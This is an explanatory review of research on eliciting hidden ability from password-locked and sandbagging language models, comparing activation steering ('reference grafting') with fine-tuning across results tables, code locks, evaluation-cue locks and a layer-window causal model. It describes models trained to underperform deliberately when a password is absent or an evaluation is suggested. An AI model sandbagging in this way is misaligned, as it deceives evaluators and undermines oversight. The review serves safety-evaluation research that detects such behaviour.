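*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering and fine-tuning are closely related mathematically. A linear layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias, to give Wh + b. Adding αv to this output gives Wh + (b + αv), so additive steering amounts to changing the bias. LoRA changes the matrix instead, so the amount it adds depends on the input. Grafting is in between because it adds (t∗ − h·v)v, where the amount depends on the activation but the direction is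 always v.

Steering and fine-tuning can each make changes that the other can't. In a transformer layer, the MLP takes an input x, computes features F(x), and adds them back to x. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, point out that changing the MLP's output weights alters F(x) but leaves x unchanged, while editing the sum afterwards usually can't change one part without the other. Even so, their activation edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. But they trained these edits on example answers, as in fine-tuning, and let them vary with the input, so we can't infer from this result how well a direction found by subtracting two averages will do.

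Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills as well as recover hidden ones, whereas Turner and colleagues doubt that activation edits can add a skill. This may be an advantage of activation edits for an evaluator who wants to know what a model was hiding. A graft uses the same v and t∗ for every question, so it can't indicate which answer is right. If accuracy rises far above chance, the answers must have come from the model itself. A gain from fine-tuning on correct answers may instead come from new learning, as Oak's outsized gain from training showed.

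Steering also takes less computation and memory than fine-tuning, because it requires only ordinary runs of the model, whereas fine-tuning must also compute how to adjust the weights. Tan and colleagues count 3,584 numbers in a graft at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 10,092,544 in the LoRA adapter they compare it with, about 2,800 times as many. Because a graft is one direction at one layer, researchers can compare it with other directions, which is harder to do with an adapter spread over every layer. Steering doesn't reduce the access evaluators need, though. Turner and colleagues note that commercial interfaces generally don't expose a model's activations, and someone who has the weights can usually fine-tune the model as well.

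An evaluator can undo steering by switching off the edit. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) consider this one of steering's main advantages, since full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights. The benefit is probably small for an evaluator, who can keep a copy of the original model, or detach a LoRA adapter if it hasn't been merged into the weights.

Both steering and fine-tuning can have side effects. Ostermann and colleagues warn that a direction associated with one behaviour may overlap with others, so an edit can change more than the experimenter intended. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes in two models. In each case, stronger changes increased the target behaviour until the effect levelled off, but also made the model's text less coherent and relevant. They suggest that large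 changes push activations outside the range the model learned to handle in training.

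## How much of the locked performance does steering recover?

On multiple-choice questions, reference grafting recovers nearly all the performance a password lock hides, about as much as fine-tuning does. Its results are less consistent on written answers and on locks that other researchers built. It has no effect on a few locks. Almost all the evidence comes from the same three researchers.

### The 2025 verdict

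The case against steering comes from the 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues. Le and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning elicited hidden performance on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, while additive steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning. This account is second-hand, and Le and colleagues set out to overturn that recommendation.

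The same three researchers describe the benchmark more narrowly in another paper, where Tan and colleagues write that traditional steering largely failed on circuit-broken models. They don't mention how well it worked on ordinary password locks. Both descriptions could be accurate. Grafting also fails on circuit-broken models, so if steering did worst on those models in 2025, the two teams disagree less than it seems.

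Le and colleagues think steering failed in 2025 because adding a vector doesn't set the coordinate to its unlocked value and because Hofstätter and colleagues chose the layers by hand. But they don't report results for additive steering on their own locks, so their experiments can show that grafting works, but not that adding a vector at the same layers would have failed.

### Eleven multiple-choice locks

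Le and colleagues password-locked eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Easy, a grade-school science dataset. They repeated the experiment three to six times for each model with different random seeds, which change how the questions are split and how training proceeds. They built each graft from about 40 pairs of runs, applied it at five layers, and tested it on 100 questions that they had not used to train the lock or build the graft.

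The table shows the average percentage of the gap that each method recovered across repeats, with standard deviations. Le and colleagues report only averages for weight noise and the random direction.

| Model | Gap | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Deactivation | Weight noise | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.80 | 98 ± 3 | 102 ± 1 | 34 ± 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.88 | 98 ± 2 | 101 ± 4 | 97 ± 4 | 1 | 1 |
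| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.96 | 98 ± 1 | 100 ± 1 | 61 ± 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.98 | 94 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 | 6 ± 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 101 ± 2 | 101 ± 2 | 77 ± 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 99 ± 1 | 103 ± 4 | 90 ± 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77 | 101 ± 2 | 99 ± 2 | 96 ± 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 96 ± 2 | 92 ± 6 | 68 ± 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 98 ± 1 | 90 ± 10 | 25 ± 31 | 0 | 0 |
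| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 99 ± 1 | 102 ± 5 | 74 ± 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.96 | 100 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 | 101 ± 2 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the locked performance and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Fine-tuning did better on six models and grafting on three, and they tied on two. Their averages were 99% and 98%. A recovery slightly above 100% only means that the model got one or two more questions right than it did with the password.

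These experiments are too small to detect a difference of a few points. An accuracy of 0.9 on 100 questions has a standard error of 0.03, and most models had only three repeats. Grafting trailed fine-tuning by at most about six questions in 100, on Qwen2.5-32B, and led by at most about seven, on Gemma-2-2B. Le and colleagues claim only that it matches fine-tuning. They don't state how many demonstrations they used for fine-tuning, but this hardly matters here because fine-tuning already recovered almost all of the locked performance.

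Deactivation, which sets the coordinate to zero, recovered 66% on average but was very unreliable. It fully unlocked Gemma-2-27B but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-32B. Results also varied between locks in the same model, with a standard deviation of 43 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Elsewhere in the paper, Le and colleagues give deactivation's recovery on Llama-3-8B as 34%, half the figure in the table. They attribute the failures to a threshold that the coordinate must cross before the model unlocks, which setting it to zero doesn't always achieve.

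Weight noise comes from a 2025 paper by Tice and colleagues. As Niyigaba and colleagues describe it, an evaluator adds random noise to all of a model's weights, hoping to disrupt the underperformance before the underlying skill. If the model improves under noise, this may be a sign that it had been performing below its ability. On the eleven locked models, noise recovered at most 3% of the locked performance.

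Niyigaba and colleagues also found that weight noise does badly on trained locks. With noise, the two password-locked Mistral models from the 2025 benchmark scored about 16%, worse than guessing, and their circuit-broken versions scored almost zero. Noise did better on models that had only been told to underperform. It raised MMLU accuracy by 29 points for Qwen3-32B and 9 for Mistral-24B. Llama-3.3-70B gained 24 points on average, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points over five trials. Noise slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score. Weight noise is therefore a weak baseline for password locks, and a method that beats it may still perform poorly.

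### Harder questions and unlucky runs

ARC-Easy is a fairly undemanding test. The models answer with one letter and no written reasoning, and the large gaps in the table mean they get most questions right when unlocked. The locks therefore hide knowledge that a model can retrieve in a single step. These results don't show whether grafting would recover a skill that requires many steps.

Le and colleagues also tested locks on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Grafting recovered 102% of the gap on biology and 101% on cybersecurity in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 97% and 100% in a 14-billion-parameter one. These questions are closer to what a safety evaluator would ask, although each answer is still one letter. The figures are probably less precise, because the gaps can be much smaller. In a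 related experiment, the gaps on cybersecurity questions were only 0.3 to 0.5.

In that experiment, Le and colleagues trained many more locks on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, with five locks per size on each of four question sets: ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. When they built and tested the graft on the same question set, average recovery was 99% at 1.5 billion parameters, 95% at 3 billion, 94% at 7 billion and 87% at 14 billion.

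The lower average at 14 billion parameters comes mostly from ARC-Easy. The five locks had gaps between 0.90 and 0.98, so each hid nearly all of the model's ability. Across the five, grafting recovered 8%, 10%, 67%, 98% and 101%. The main table gives 98 ± 1 for the same model on the same questions, from three runs. That small standard deviation makes grafting look far more reliable than it was in the larger experiment. Two of the eight runs across both experiments recovered 10% or less.

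Le and colleagues attribute the two near-failures to the search for layers, which sometimes selects too few. This is plausible because the locks were strong and the same kind of edit worked on the others. But an evaluator has to rely on the search too. An evaluator who steered one of the two bad cases would have seen the model answer about one question in ten correctly, and could not have told from that result whether the model lacked the knowledge or the search had picked the wrong layers.

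The figures in the table come from forced-choice scoring, but they don't seem to depend on that method. When Le and colleagues had four of the locked models generate their answers instead, grafting recovered 93% to 101%.

### Locks that another team built

The eleven locks are limited as evidence because the people who developed the graft also built them. Le and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on three locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. This is the most direct test of the 2025 conclusion, since Hofstätter's team had already set the weights, the password and the WMDP questions.

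Grafting recovered 99% of the gap on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B model and 94% on the base model. A random direction recovered roughly nothing, and the edit did not reduce performance when the password was present. If additive steering failed on these two models in 2025, grafting can recover performance that additive steering did not.

These two locks are not especially strong, though, since prompting also opened them in the tests by Niyigaba and colleagues. A method that opens them may still fail on a lock that resists prompting.

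On the third released model, Gemma-2-9B, grafting recovered only 44%, whereas Le and colleagues had recovered 99% from a Gemma-2-9B model they locked themselves. Both locks were trained into the same underlying model, so the difference probably comes from how the two teams trained them or from the questions they used. Le and colleagues describe the 44% recovery as partial and don't explain it. Part of it could come from guessing.

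Three models are a very small sample, but they are the only ones in these experiments with ordinary password locks built by another team. Steering partially succeeded on one of the three, a much weaker record than eleven successes out of eleven. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar lock should probably expect results somewhere between the two.

### The same number of examples

A comparison with fine-tuning is more informative when both methods get the same questions. In *Activation Flow*, Tan and colleagues gave each method 4, 10 or 40 ARC-Easy questions and tested it on 100 others. For fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA adapter on the correct answers. For grafting, they recorded the model's activations on the same questions with the password, and edited a single layer. They repeated this with 20 sets of 4 questions, 8 sets of 10 and 2 sets of 40. The table gives the average accuracy on their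 three password-locked models.

| Model | Accuracy locked | Accuracy unlocked | Method | 4 questions | 10 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.94 | Grafting | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| | | | Fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.02 | 0.89 | Grafting | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| | | | Fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.91 | Grafting | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
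| | | | Fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Grafting recovered all of the locked performance with four questions on both the Qwen and Llama locks, while fine-tuning needed ten on Qwen and forty on Llama. A graft estimates one direction and one number from averages, which takes few examples, whereas fine-tuning has to adjust millions of weights using a few single-letter answers. Grafting can therefore do better than fine-tuning when there are very few examples, at least on multiple-choice questions.

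However, the comparison is uneven because the graft uses activations from runs with the password, which give it information that fine-tuning doesn't have. An evaluator who knows the password could put it in the prompt instead. The comparison shows how easily each method can undo a lock, but not which one an evaluator without the password should use.

Grafting had no effect on the Mistral lock. Accuracy stayed at 0.02 however many questions it used, and no layer did better than 0.03. Grafting also had no effect on a second lock in Qwen2.5-7B, though it fully unlocked the first. In an earlier set of experiments, excluding the circuit-broken models, Tan and colleagues' single-layer grafts recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs and fell short of that in the other five.

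Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the Mistral lock, but it was erratic too. The 0.70 is an average of only two runs, with a standard error of 0.23, which implies that one run reached about 0.93 and the other about 0.47. An evaluator could have detected hidden ability from even the worse run, since 0.47 is well above both the model's locked score and guessing, but could not have detected it from the graft. Le and colleagues' eleven models included no Mistral, so their table may leave out a family on which grafting is less dependable. However, their success with the two released Mistral models suggests that the problem depends on the lock as well as the model.

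### Writing code

Hofstätter and colleagues reportedly found that only fine-tuning could elicit locked code-writing ability. To test this, Le and colleagues trained locks using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with tests. Each model learned to write MBPP's own solution when given the password, and otherwise to write the solution produced by TinyLlama-1.1B, a much weaker model. They used separate problems for training the lock, choosing the layers and measuring recovery.

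During evaluation, the graft was applied at every token while the locked model wrote its program. The program counted as correct if it passed the tests on the first attempt.

The table shows recovery as a percentage of the gap over three runs. The last column shows how many percentage points the pass rate changed when the researchers applied the graft to a model that already had the password.

| Model | Gap | Grafting | Deactivation | Effect of grafting with the password |
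|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.39 | 99 ± 11 | 92 ± 19 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.58 | 92 ± 3 | 51 ± 43 | −4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.24 | 105 ± 6 | 95 ± 5 | +1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 39 ± 14 | 19 ± 24 | −22 |

Grafting got the three models that specialise in code to write working programs again by changing just one coordinate at a few layers. This is the best evidence that steering can undo a lock that makes a model imitate a weaker one, and not only a lock that makes it give wrong answers.

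The result on Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, is harder to interpret. Grafting recovered 39% of a 44-point gap, or about 17 points, which left the model 27 points below its unlocked score. But the same graft lowered the unlocked model's score by 22 points, so the two grafted models scored only about five points apart. This suggests that the graft removed most of the lock's effect but also damaged the model's coding ability, although the runs varied too much to be sure. Either way, an evaluator would have greatly underestimated what the model can do.

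Le and colleagues also tried grafting on StarCoder2-7B, another code model. It recovered 82% of the gap but lowered the unlocked score by 12 points. They ran this test only once and don't count it as evidence.

It is unclear how far these results answer the 2025 conclusion about code. Le and colleagues tested locks they had built themselves, not the code locks from the benchmark. They acknowledge that their locks may be fairly easy to open, since deactivation alone recovered over 90% of the gap on two of the four models. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether grafting would work on a harder lock. They report no fine-tuning results for these models, so the claim that grafting matches fine-tuning applies only to multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning sets a high standard on code, where it often needs only one good demonstration.

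### Rewards and instructions in place of a password

Le and colleagues also tested grafting on the models they had trained to answer wrongly when a cue in the prompt suggested an evaluation. They trained these models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a model tries each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than the rest. They worded the test cue in a way the models had not seen in training.

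The resulting Qwen2.5-1.5B model scored 0.85 without the cue and 0.04 with it. Grafting recovered an average of 99% of the gap over three runs, compared with 10% for a random direction. It recovered 101% on Qwen3-4B and 95% on Llama-3.2-3B. These models had no fixed password, so how a password works doesn't fully explain grafting's success on the eleven locks.

But the models in these tests still answered with a single letter, so all of the underperformance had to show up at one token, where the researchers recorded the activations. Grafting worked much less well when they trained a version that generated its answers freely. On three of the four usable runs, no graft recovered the hidden performance without damaging the model's fluency. On the fourth, a graft at a single layer worked.

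Le and colleagues attribute this to the free-writing models spreading the suppression over many tokens, so that no single position reveals it. This seems to conflict with the success on code, where the models also wrote long answers, but the code experiments used a different vector, averaged over all the tokens of a program. The researchers consider it an open question whether grafting can work on freely written answers in general. This limitation matters because many of the most important tasks in a safety evaluation, such as planning an attack or carrying out research, require long answers.

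Steering has also had mixed results on models that had only been told to answer wrongly. In two models with large gaps, Le and colleagues recovered 85% to 102% of the gap. In a wider test of five models, recovery ranged from 24% to 100%, but three of them had gaps of 0.14 or less, too small for the percentage to mean much. In the other two, grafting recovered 91% of a gap of 0.90 in Llama-3-8B and 24% of a gap of 0.42 in the older Llama-2-7B. The steered Llama-2 model scored about 0.32, half of its 0.64 when told to answer honestly.

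Tan and colleagues had somewhat better results with three newer models. Using forty questions and an edit at one layer, they raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.04 to 0.96, the same as its honest score, and Llama-3-8B to 0.91, just below its honest score of 0.93. Mistral-7B was again the exception. It reached 0.75, while fine-tuning on the same number of questions reached 0.88.

### Evidence from other teams

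No other team appears to have published a test of reference grafting on password-locked models, though Le and colleagues' paper dates only from August 2026. The two papers by Tan and colleagues have the same three authors and use similar locks, so they add new tests of the method but not an independent check on it.

Tan and colleagues report that Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recovered hidden performance from locked models by removing the coordinate along a contrast direction, or reversing its sign, over a range of layers. Removing the coordinate is the same as deactivation, so this result is some independent evidence that a contrast direction carries the lock. It doesn't confirm that setting the coordinate to its unlocked value works as well as fine-tuning.

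Niyigaba and colleagues edit the activations of attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that carry information from one token to another, without using a contrast direction. They compare honest and sandbagging runs to find heads whose activity becomes less closely related to that of the other heads in their group, then set the output of those heads to zero at the last token of the prompt.

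On models told to sandbag, switching off the selected heads raised MMLU accuracy from 24% to 53% for Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% for Qwen3-32B. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect on either model. Fine-tuning all the weights on four demonstrations gave 68% for Mistral and 64% for Qwen3, so the edit did as well as this rather weak form of fine-tuning on Qwen3 and considerably worse on Mistral. Still, the edit recovered a notable amount of performance with no training and no information about the answers.

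Another version learns the edit to each head from correct answers. On the password-locked Mistral models from the 2025 benchmark, it reached 52% on both the base and the instruction-following version. Fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations reached at most 39% on the base version and 21% on the instruction-following one. This supports the view that changing a few activations can work better than changing the weights when there are very few examples. But the learned edit is closer to fine-tuning than to a vector built by subtracting two averages, and overall it did no better than putting five solved questions in the prompt.

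## Does it matter whether the vector is added or the activation is set to a target value?

Le and colleagues think additive steering fails because performance stays low until the coordinate passes a threshold, and then most of it returns over a short distance. Grafting moves the coordinate past the threshold, whereas adding a vector or zeroing the coordinate may leave it short. Their measurements support this explanation for zeroing, but the explanation works less well for adding, because adding the right amount at one layer moves a typical locked activation to exactly the same place as grafting.

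### The gate and its threshold

Le and colleagues measured the gate on wrong-answer locks in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They set the coordinate to a series of values, from its locked average to its unlocked average and beyond, and measured accuracy on held-out questions at each value. Accuracy remained at the locked level at first, then rose steeply, and was flat beyond the unlocked average. Over three runs, the midpoint of the rise was 61% of the way from the locked average to the unlocked one, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Accuracy went from 10% to 90% of the rise over 32% of that distance, compared with 80% for a linear increase.

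The locked coordinate in this model is about −28 and the unlocked one about +68, so they are 96 units apart. The midpoint is therefore near −28 + 0.61 × 96 = +31.

| Point | Coordinate | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Locked average | −28 | 0% |
| Zero, where deactivation puts it | 0 | 29% |
| Locked average plus half the difference | +20 | 50% |
| Midpoint of the rise in accuracy | +31 | 61% |
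| Unlocked average, where grafting puts it | +68 | 100% |

Deactivation recovered 34% of the gap on average in the main results for this model, and 26% according to the paper's discussion of the gate. If the rise is symmetrical, it should have recovered almost nothing, because it stops at 0 and most of the rise happens between about +15 and +46. The runs varied widely, so zero was probably far enough in some locks but not in others. Guessing could also explain part of the recovery.

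A gradual process could produce the same curve as the switch inside the model that the word "gate" suggests. Under forced-choice scoring, an answer is correct when the right letter scores higher than the others. If moving the coordinate steadily raises the right letter's score, each answer changes from wrong to right at some point, and accuracy rises steeply where most of these changes happen.

Models without a password lock respond to steering in a similar way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the share of responses matching a chosen persona follows an S-shaped curve as the added vector gets longer. The log-odds of the behaviour (the logarithm of the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't) rise linearly with the vector's length. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also reports mostly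 S-shaped curves for concepts such as joy and evil.

A smooth S-shaped curve with the midpoint and width that Le and colleagues measured would complete about 1% of its rise by zero and over 99% by the unlocked average, so we can't tell from their sweep whether the lock contains a switch. Plotting the log-odds of the correct letter against the coordinate would be more informative, because a switch should make the log-odds jump, while a gradual process should produce a nearly straight line. Either way, an evaluator whose edit moves the coordinate only a third of the way will recover very little.

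### Why zeroing is enough for some models

If the average coordinate is a in the locked condition and b in the unlocked one, zero lies a fraction −a/(b − a) of the way from a to b. Deactivation should work when this fraction is above the threshold. With a threshold of 61% and averages on opposite sides of zero, the locked average has to be at least 1.6 times as far from zero as the unlocked one. The Qwen2.5-1.5B lock falls far short of this ratio, because its locked average is 28 from zero and its unlocked average is 68.

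When the unlocked coordinate is near zero, deactivation is almost the same edit as grafting, and *Centered Ablation* (2026) proves that the two are identical when it is exactly zero. Le and colleagues say the unlocked coordinate is near zero in their Qwen3-4B locks. They report 93% recovery from deactivation in those locks, although their main results give 77%. The unlocked coordinate is also near zero in models that had only been told to answer wrongly, and the range of coordinates that restores accuracy in those models includes zero.

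The evidence across all eleven models is weaker. Le and colleagues found that deactivation tends to work better when the unlocked coordinate is small, but they describe this relationship as weak. It may be weak because the effect also depends on the locked coordinate. Suppose one model has a locked average of −100 and an unlocked average of +40, and another has −10 and +40. Zero is 71% of the way from the locked average to the unlocked one in the first model and 20% in the second, so deactivation should unlock only the first. Le and colleagues give both averages only for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so we can't check whether the position of zero predicts the results on the other ten models.

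Zeroing can also damage a model. Marshall and colleagues point out that typical activations often lie far from zero, so a coordinate of zero doesn't necessarily mean the behaviour is absent. When they zeroed the refusal direction in Hermes Eagle, a recurrent language model, it produced a meaningless string of numbers and word fragments. When they instead set the coordinate to its average over prompts the model doesn't refuse, the model wrote fluent text. A failed deactivation may therefore have pushed the activations to values the model can't use, as well as stopping short of the threshold.

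### Where adding and setting differ

A locked activation has a coordinate of −28 + d along the contrast direction, where −28 is the locked average and d is the activation's deviation from it. Adding the full difference of 96 units gives a coordinate of 68 + d, while grafting gives 68. Both edits change the activation only along this direction, so their results differ only by d and are identical when d is zero.

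Adding 96 units leaves an activation below the midpoint of +31 only if it started at least 37 units below the locked average. Le and colleagues don't report how widely the coordinate varies between questions, but they do report that it distinguishes locked from unlocked runs almost perfectly, so the variation is probably small compared with 96. Some activations would end up above +68, but accuracy stayed level there in the sweep. On these numbers, adding the full difference at one suitable layer should unlock most questions.

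Additive steering could still fail if the strength was wrong. Whether it reaches the unlocked coordinate depends on how much the experimenter adds, although Le and colleagues argue that it doesn't reach it. Adding half the difference brings the average coordinate to +20, which is below the midpoint, and adding 10 units brings it only to −18. An experimenter who tried several small strengths would see almost no improvement from any of them and might wrongly conclude that the direction was useless.

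Too much strength also causes problems. *Painless Activation Steering* recommends a strength of about 1, or one full difference between the two averages, for changing the behaviour of ordinary models. Its search for the best strength went as high as 32 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and the resulting vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Le and colleagues don't say what strengths Hofstätter and colleagues tried in 2025, so we can't tell from their account whether strength was the problem.

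The two methods differ much more when an experimenter edits several layers. If an edit at one layer succeeds and the following layers compute roughly what they would have computed with the password, the coordinate is already near its unlocked value at the next edited layer. Grafting there changes little, but adding that layer's full difference overshoots by the whole amount. If the layer had the same two averages as before, the coordinate would go from 68 to 164. Le and colleagues graft at up to five layers, and adding the full difference at all five could badly distort the activations. An experimenter can avoid this by editing only one layer, which was enough for grafting in most of Tan and colleagues' runs.

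The edits also differ at tokens before the last one in the prompt, where neither team measured the coordinate. Suppose a token in the middle of the question has a coordinate of 10 with or without the password, so it needs no edit. Adding the full difference still moves it to 106, and grafting moves it to 68. Which edit does more harm depends on the usual coordinates of those tokens.

The effect of adding the vector may build up over a long answer. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) describes this problem in models that generate speech. Each new piece of speech depends on the pieces before it, so the effect of adding the same amount at every step compounds. If the experimenter instead sets the coordinate to a target value, the change shrinks to zero once the model reaches the target. Adding could also have a compounding effect when a locked model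 writes a program, but this is a guess because the experiments on code locks didn't include adding.

Le and colleagues call their code locks "largely additive" because deactivation recovered most of the gap on two of the code models. But deactivation moves each activation by a different amount, so this result doesn't directly test adding a vector. It does suggest that zero lies beyond the threshold in those locks.

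### The missing comparison

The experiments by Le and colleagues did not include adding the contrast vector, and neither did those on the causal model by Tan and colleagues. The claim that adding failed because it didn't set the coordinate is therefore an inference from the shape of the gate. A poor choice of layer or too little strength would explain the 2025 result just as well.

The most direct comparison of the two edits is about refusal rather than password locks. Marshall and colleagues tested both on harmful and harmless prompts, editing every token at one layer near the middle of each model and using Llama 3 70B to identify refusals. With adding, the chance of refusal at a given strength depended heavily on the type of prompt, because adding shifts the activation by the same amount however strongly the prompt already triggers refusal. With setting, the chance of refusal was much more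 similar across the two types, though control was still imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, setting worked best when the target was beyond the average for refused or accepted prompts by half the difference between the two averages, so the average itself isn't a uniquely good target.

This advantage probably matters less for password-locked models. Harmful and harmless prompts start at quite different coordinates, so adding the same amount to both leaves them far apart. The test questions for a locked model all lack the password, so they should start much closer together, which makes d small.

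*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, also gives some reason to doubt that exact targets matter. One of its experiments steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Raising a feature to its target only when it was below the target worked about as well as always setting it to the target. So lowering values that were already too high, which setting does and adding can't, made little difference. The experiment used ordinary concepts, so it is only indirect evidence about locks.

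An experiment on the Mistral password locks released by Hofstätter and colleagues could settle the question, since grafting is known to recover at least 94% of the gap on them. Researchers would first repeat the additive steering from 2025 and confirm that it fails. They would then change one thing at a time:

- **Layer:** add the vector at the layer where a single graft works best.
- **Strength:** try amounts from a quarter of the full difference to twice the difference, and choose between them on separate questions.
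- **Number of layers:** compare one layer with five, using the same layers for adding and grafting.
- **Tokens:** compare editing only the last token with editing all of them.

They should also record each question's coordinate after the edit. If the full difference at one layer recovers as much as grafting does, the additive operation didn't cause the 2025 failure. If it recovers less and mostly misses questions whose coordinates are still below the threshold, Le and colleagues are right about the cause. If it also misses questions whose coordinates are well past the threshold, the coordinate at the last token can't be the whole explanation, and they should check the edits to other tokens first. With eight strengths and 100 questions, each layer needs only 800 short runs of the model and no training.

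### A password may not affect every token equally

Both edits are crude compared with what a prompt does inside a model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a response under a steering instruction, then ran the model on that response with and without the instruction. They measured the instruction's effect as the difference in activations at each token. On responses steered towards sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was strong at some tokens and nearly absent at others. They saw the same pattern with other instructions and models.

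Neither edit reproduces this pattern, because adding shifts every token's activation by the same amount and grafting sets every token to the same coordinate. Heyman and Vandeputte criticise both methods for this reason. Their alternative uses a small function, trained to imitate the prompt, to calculate a strength for each token from its activation. It did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially on responses that remained coherent.

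A password is also part of a prompt, so its effect may well vary across tokens. This should matter little on multiple-choice questions, where a single token determines the answer and grafting already recovers nearly everything, but it could matter a lot in long answers. When Le and colleagues grafted a code lock in Qwen3-4B, the model's score fell even with the password present, as we might expect if the right coordinate for some tokens differs from the average. But the same method worked well on three models specialised for code, so an edit doesn't have to reproduce the password's effect exactly. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the password's effect at each token of a correct program and checking whether grafting does most harm where the effect is unusually weak or strong.

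Heyman and Vandeputte's method would be harder to use on a password-locked model than a simple graft would be. It learns from responses that the model wrote when prompted successfully, so an evaluator would need the password, or another prompt that works, to produce the training examples.

### Changing behaviour and adding ability

Steering has a poor record of making ordinary models better at difficult questions. *Painless Activation Steering* covers three models and 18 tasks. It adds vectors built from questions that each model had answered correctly and incorrectly. The vectors improved performance on all 15 behaviour tasks, which concerned social bias, moral judgement, truthfulness and sycophancy. Performance on the two alignment tasks, truthfulness and sycophancy, rose by 34.8% on average. The other three tasks tested knowledge and reasoning: OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge and questions from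 the LSAT, a law school entrance exam. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on all three, but the other two models showed little or no consistent gain.

This is weaker evidence against using steering to recover hidden performance than it may seem, even though evaluators care about knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model that answers a science question wrongly may not know the answer, and a fixed vector can't supply it. But a password-locked model can answer the question when it has the password, so unlocking it is more like changing a behaviour, from giving wrong answers to giving right ones, than like teaching it science.

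Both kinds of experiment used OpenBookQA, so the results on it show the difference. Tan and colleagues built grafts on ARC-Easy and applied them to OpenBookQA without adjustment. Excluding the circuit-broken locks, the grafts recovered at least 70% of the gap in 25 of 33 runs, with a median of 82%. The comparison isn't exact, because these were grafts rather than added vectors and the models differed. The vectors were also built differently. A password gives two activations for the same question, whereas one version of the method in *Painless Activation Steering* compares questions the model got right with other questions it got wrong, so its vector may partly encode what the questions were about.

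It is less clear whether the finding applies to locks that imitate a weaker model, because the locked model may not compute the strong answer while it is locked. Grafting worked on three such code locks, but the programs were short.

The weak results on ordinary models could help an evaluator interpret a gain. If a fixed vector rarely improves knowledge and reasoning in a model with no hidden capability, a large improvement on those tasks is a reason to suspect that the tested model was underperforming. It isn't proof, because the distilled DeepSeek model improved on all three tasks even though no one had locked it.

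## How does the choice of layer decide whether steering works?

An edit of the right size can still fail at the wrong layer. Tan and colleagues explain this with a causal model in which some layers write a signal to underperform onto the contrast direction, and a later layer reads that signal and determines the answer. An edit works only if it is made between the two. In their experiments, a single edit at a well-chosen layer unlocked 28 of 33 locked models. No single layer worked on the other five, so a poor choice of layer can explain only some of steering's failures.

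### Writing the signal, then fixing the answer

Tan and colleagues split the activation at the last prompt token into its coordinate along the contrast direction and the remainder, which they call the complement.

In their model, a locked run goes through four steps:

1. The complement carries the information that the password is missing.
2. Early layers read this information and write a signal to underperform onto the coordinate.
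3. A later layer reads both the coordinate and the complement, and writes an answer into the complement. Tan and colleagues call this the answer commit.
4. The remaining layers carry the answer to the output, and the coordinate no longer affects it.

The coordinate has been compared to a sticky note on an exam paper. The model writes itself a note to sandbag, then reads the note and writes its answer on the page. Erasing the note at too early a layer does nothing because the model writes it again, and erasing it at too late a layer does nothing because the answer is already on the page.

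This leads to what they call the window rule. A single graft at layer ℓ restores the hidden performance exactly when

last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commit

Suppose layer 14 is the last to write the signal, and the first commit reads the output of layer 20. A graft works at any layer from 14 through 20. It changes a layer's output after the layer has finished writing, so at layer 14 it overwrites the last write, and at layer 20 it still comes before the commit. A graft at layer 10 fails because later layers write the signal again, and a graft at layer 23 fails because the answer is already in the complement.

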